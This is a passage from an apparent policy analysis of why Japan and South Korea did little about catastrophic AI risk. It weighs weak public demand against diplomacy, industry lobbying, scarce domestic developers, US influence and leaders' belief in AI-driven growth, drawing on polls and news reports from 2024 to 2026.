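These reviews may overstate the effect because pollsters mostly ask about issues already in the news, where politicians are most likely to be paying attention to voters. *Democracy's Denominator* instead drew its issues from the national policy agenda. It found little or no relationship between opinion and policy across hundreds of issues in the United States between 1947 and 2000.

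Studies that start from poll questions can overstate how often policy matches public opinion. Suppose a government deals with 100 issues and pollsters ask about 20 of them. If policy matches majority opinion on 15 of the 20, the match in a study based on polls will be 75%. If policy matches opinion on only half of the other 80, as it would by chance, the match across all 100 is 55%.

Catastrophic AI risk in Japan and South Korea is like the 80 issues that pollsters ignored. Officials and companies usually settle policy on such issues between themselves, which political scientists call quiet politics. Weak public demand then matters mainly because it leaves the decision to officials and companies.

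Most of the research on public opinion and policy measures correlations, and an event such as a terrorist attack can change both at the same time. Researchers also distinguish the public's priorities from its positions, because a parliament can take up an issue that voters care about and then pass a law most of them dislike. American findings may not apply to Japan, where the Liberal Democratic Party has governed for most of the time since 1955.

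The Japanese and South Korean governments have done much to promote AI even though few voters mention it, which is good evidence that politicians don't act only on voters' priorities. Low priority among voters therefore can't be the whole reason they did so little about AI's gravest risks.

However, voters do care about the economy, and both governments treat AI as economic policy. Public opinion could therefore still explain the weak political support, but through strong demand for growth, which might have outweighed even moderate demand for safety.

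South Korea's 2024 deepfake law is the clearest case in which politicians followed the public, but no powerful group opposed it. AI companies would probably oppose strict rules on frontier models, so the same public anger might achieve less.

### The American retreat of 2025

The United States withdrew from frontier safety policy in 2025 although its public was far more concerned about AI than Japan's or South Korea's. In January, on his first day back in office, President Donald Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. In February, the United States declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. In June, the administration removed the word "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute.

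At a White House ceremony for Chinese President Xi Jinping in September 2026, Trump ruled out new rules to slow AI development, according to Jeong Hyun-jung (정현정, 2026) in *美·中 AI 규제 온도차*. Xi, who faces no competitive elections, stressed that AI must stay under human control.

By then Americans had more specific worries. CBS News found that most were afraid AI models would act on their own to harm people. In the October AP-NORC poll that Fortune published, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. About half said it was highly important for the government to promote innovation, and slightly fewer said the same about competing with China, which Trump gave as his reason for not slowing down.

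The same poll suggests why this disapproval posed little electoral threat. Few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI, so worried voters had no obvious party to reward. Jain's poll had also shown that few voters ranked AI among their top issues.

Most American voters were worried about AI but did not treat it as a leading issue. The American case therefore shows that worry is not enough to produce safety policy. It does not show whether voters would get such policy if they made AI a priority. The comparison is also imperfect because the United States is home to the leading AI companies and has more to lose from restricting them. Still, if a Japanese newspaper had found in 2024 that 60% of its readers feared extinction from AI, that alone would probably not have changed the law.

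### Safety measures that the public did not demand

Governments can adopt safety measures without public demand, and both countries have done so several times. Japan opened an AI Safety Institute in February 2024 and South Korea opened one that November, and neither came after a public campaign on loss of control. South Korea's parliament also gave developers of the largest models a legal duty to manage risks that voters had hardly noticed.

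Japan's revision of its AI plan in June 2026 is the clearest case of a government acting without apparent public pressure. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reports that the government reopened the plan about six months after adopting it because the technology was advancing so quickly. The draft highlighted cyberattacks that exploit AI, with advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind, and promised closer cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers. It appeared about four months before the surge in data breaches, so public alarm over them can't have prompted it. The short news report may have left out earlier pressure, but the hurried consultation that followed gives little reason to think officials were responding to a campaign.

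Governments elsewhere have also endorsed safety measures without pressure from voters. On 21 September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission called for independent evaluation of frontier models and mandatory testing before release (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The signatories included ministers from Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, monarchies whose rulers don't need to win elections.

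Almost all of these measures cost little, since each was a research institute, a revised plan or a signature. South Korea's legal duty could cost companies more, but the ministry was slow to settle its details. No government in these examples had to stop a company from releasing a profitable model. Governments may be able to take early steps without public demand but still need it for expensive ones, which neither country has yet attempted.

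### Five rival explanations

Other explanations could account for the weak support as well as or better than public opinion, and more than one could be true.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Foreign ministries made the promises without needing voters | Governments sign ambitious texts abroad, and little happens once a measure needs money or a vote in parliament |
| Companies lobbied against binding rules | Laws become weaker on the points where companies objected |
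| Few domestic companies build frontier models | Politicians lose interest in frontier safety, or regulate freely because the cost falls on foreigners |
| Governments followed Washington | Support rises and falls with American policy |
| Leaders believed in growth through AI | Leaders argue for speed even when they know about the risks and nobody presses them |

Japan's behaviour in November 2026 closely fits the explanation about foreign ministries. On 9 November Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae joined a France-hosted meeting by video link and named loss of control and the use of AI in cyberattacks as new security challenges. *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026) reports that she also wanted Japan to host an AI summit soon.

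Japan signed the declaration that came out of the meeting. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) mentions loss of control and cites both the Hiroshima process and the Seoul commitments. Its signatories commit to ensuring "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities set or recognise, which goes further than the Hiroshima code. Japan's AI law contains no such standards.

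At home, however, the government presented the ruling party on 25 November with an outline for its revised national security documents, which will declare Japan's aim of becoming the leading AI nation after the United States and China (*Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China*, 2026). Around the same time, a government council began discussing how to ease regulations that hold back AI and self-driving vehicles, and it aims to finish its recommendations around May 2027 (News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*).

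Diplomacy explains why Japan made promises that voters had not asked for, but not why nobody in Japan pursued them afterwards. Weak public demand or lobbying must explain that.

The diplomatic explanation fits South Korea less well. South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit, yet it is missing from the first list of signatories to the September call and from the Paris Declaration. Voters do not seem to have objected to signing, so diplomats with a free hand could have signed. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, which noted that neither South Korea nor Japan had signed in September, warned against treating a missing signature as opposition. France had not signed in September either, yet it hosted the November meeting.

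Industry lobbying explains why the laws are weak better than it explains the lack of interest in catastrophic risk. Japan's expert panel heard mostly from companies and proposed few binding rules, yet the clearest request to address loss of control came from an industry association, JEITA. In South Korea, the safety duty for the largest models stayed in the law despite the lobbying.

Domestic frontier developers are scarce. Of 271 very large AI models released between 2020 and 2024, the United States and China developed 223 and South Korea 14, according to Chang. A country with few developers might leave frontier safety to others, or it might find regulation easy because most of the cost would fall on foreign companies. Because the shortage could lead to either outcome, it is hard to test as an explanation for weak political support. The leaders of Iceland, Kenya and Moldova signed the September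 call even though their countries have no frontier developers.

South Korea is also trying to change its position. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026) reports that the country plans to start a frontier AI programme in March 2027, separate from its existing project to build a national foundation model. The new programme's budget is 4.7 trillion won, almost nine times the 530 billion won that Chang reports for the existing project up to 2027. South Korean politicians should take more interest in frontier safety as the new programme grows if the lack of domestic developers was the main obstacle to political support, and less if they see safety rules as a burden on a national champion.

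Some evidence suggests that the two governments did not simply follow Washington. Japan signed the Paris Declaration although the United States did not. South Korea's parliament created the safety duty in December 2024, after Trump won the election, and the government let it take effect a year into his term. When Trump ordered US agencies to call AI "super intelligence", South Korea's science ministry said it had no plans to adopt the term, even though its minister had used it in parliament (Lee Min-hyung (2026), in *Korea has no plans to follow US push to replace term AI*). Declining to change a word is easy, so the first two cases deserve more weight.

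Japan took little risk by signing in Paris, however, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed too. Fear of the US government might be easier to see if Japan or South Korea considered fining an American company.

South Korean leaders themselves explain their position by their belief in growth. Looking back on Lee Jae-myung's first year as president, *'AI 3대 강국' 가시권 진입 성과...지속 가능한 생태계 구축은 과제* (Yoon So-jin 윤소진, 2026) quotes his view that a country one day late in the age of AI falls a generation behind. Four days after Amodei's call for a slowdown, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wrote on social media that South Korea had no room to slow down. According to *AI에 필요한 건 '속도조절'이 아니라 '속도책임'* (An Se-jun 안세준, 2026), Bae reasoned that slowing down means something entirely different for a country that has to catch up than for one already in the lead.

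South Korea's presidential AI committee held a seminar on the question on 1 October. It chose to build up the country's own frontier models while strengthening testing and control even faster, according to Park Jong-jin (박종진, 2026), in *국가AI전략위 “AI 속도조절 없다”*. Industry representatives and experts argued that a country that slowed down alone would lose competitiveness (Seo Hyo-bin (서효빈, 2026), in *안전한 프론티어 AI 역량 확보는 선택 아닌 필수*).

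Someone can reject a slowdown and still support the Seoul commitments, which ask companies to stop only when they can't keep a severe risk below their own threshold. Bae promised brakes that work properly as well as an accelerator. Choi Dae-seon, who heads an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University, told the seminar that the categories in current law were too narrow for frontier AI and called for new technical and legal measures.

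Kim Sung-hoon, the head of the AI company Upstage, took a position much harder to reconcile with the commitments companies made in Seoul. He wanted South Korea to first acquire AI that can improve itself, and then consider safeguards in line with global trends. The companies had promised to set thresholds before a dangerous ability exists.

In South Korea, the influence of lobbying is difficult to separate from officials' own convictions, because Bae and the committee's vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, both came to government from companies that develop AI. They may share the industry's view after years of working in it, even if no company lobbied them.

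### Whether politicians and the press keep worry low

Policy may also shape public opinion. If a government presents AI as the key to growth and journalists report it that way, fear of losing control of AI may never spread widely. Politicians could then point to a calm public as a reason for doing nothing.

Two South Korean articles published minutes apart on the afternoon of 14 September 2026 told readers about the danger of AI, but framed it as a problem of international competition. The first, *AGI 향해 질주하는 AI…속도조절론 속 한국 해법은 '안전한 가속'* (Jeong Hyun-jung [정현정], 2026) in the *Electronic Times*, presented "safe acceleration" in its headline as South Korea's answer. The second, *이대론 인류멸종" VS "中 감속할까"…빅테크 덮친 'AI 속도조절' 딜레마* (Oh and Yoon [오, 윤], 2026) from the news agency Newsis, set a warning that humanity was heading for extinction against the question of whether China would slow down too.

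Bae's post appeared two days after these articles, so the reporters were not repeating it. They may have heard the argument earlier from officials or companies, or reached it themselves. Politicians and journalists could also share the view because both worry about South Korea's dependence on foreign technology.

Most South Koreans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and worry about its everyday risks has grown in Japan, despite official enthusiasm for the technology. If official promotion affects fear at all, the effect is probably strongest for risks that people can't observe themselves. People can see a colleague lose a job, but they learn about loss of control over AI only from experts, politicians and reporters.

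Governments have a more certain influence through their own surveys. Japan's communications ministry left loss of control off the list of AI risks in its survey, so officials can't use the results to gauge public concern about it.

Researchers could test the effect of framing by showing one group an article that presents Amodei's warning as a story about danger, showing another group the same facts presented as a race with China, and asking both to rank AI risks against other issues. No one seems to have done this in Japan or South Korea.

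### Which explanation fits each country

The evidence from Japan best fits the explanation that diplomats and officials made and maintained commitments that were not carried out because public demand was weak. People who wanted regulation asked for action on other risks, so officials felt no pressure to close the gap they had found in the law's coverage of loss of control.

The issues that people did raise may be getting more political support. In August 2026 the Japanese government was preparing a package of AI safety policies that might require developers to disclose their training data, according to Wu (吳), 2026, in *日本擬定跨部會AI安全政策 欲引領全球治理方向*. Some individuals had asked for this in the consultation. The package would also strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, but Wu doesn't mention any rule on loss of control. The report comes from a Taiwanese outlet and cites no Japanese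 source, so it needs confirmation. If it is right, the contrast between training data disclosure and loss of control supports the view that weak public demand explains weak political support.

More public pressure might have changed Japanese policy. The prime minister already accepts that losing control of AI is a danger, and no party seems to have campaigned against dealing with it. The main obstacles are a preference for voluntary rules and a fear of discouraging companies, but officials have been willing to reconsider these on other issues.

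In South Korea, the belief that the country must catch up explains the weak political support better than weak public demand does. Ministers already knew about the warnings without public pressure. Within days of Amodei's call to slow down, they refused, citing economic and security reasons. Weak demand meant they had less argument at home, but stronger demand would have faced opposition from the government, industry and probably many voters, who feared falling behind.

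Japan has signed texts that name loss of control but has left its own companies free of binding duties. South Korea has a binding duty for the largest models but didn't join Japan in signing the Paris Declaration. A public campaign in Japan would have to get the government to put into law what it already says abroad. One in South Korea could start with an existing law and ask Bae to show that the promised brakes work before the frontier programme begins in March 2027.
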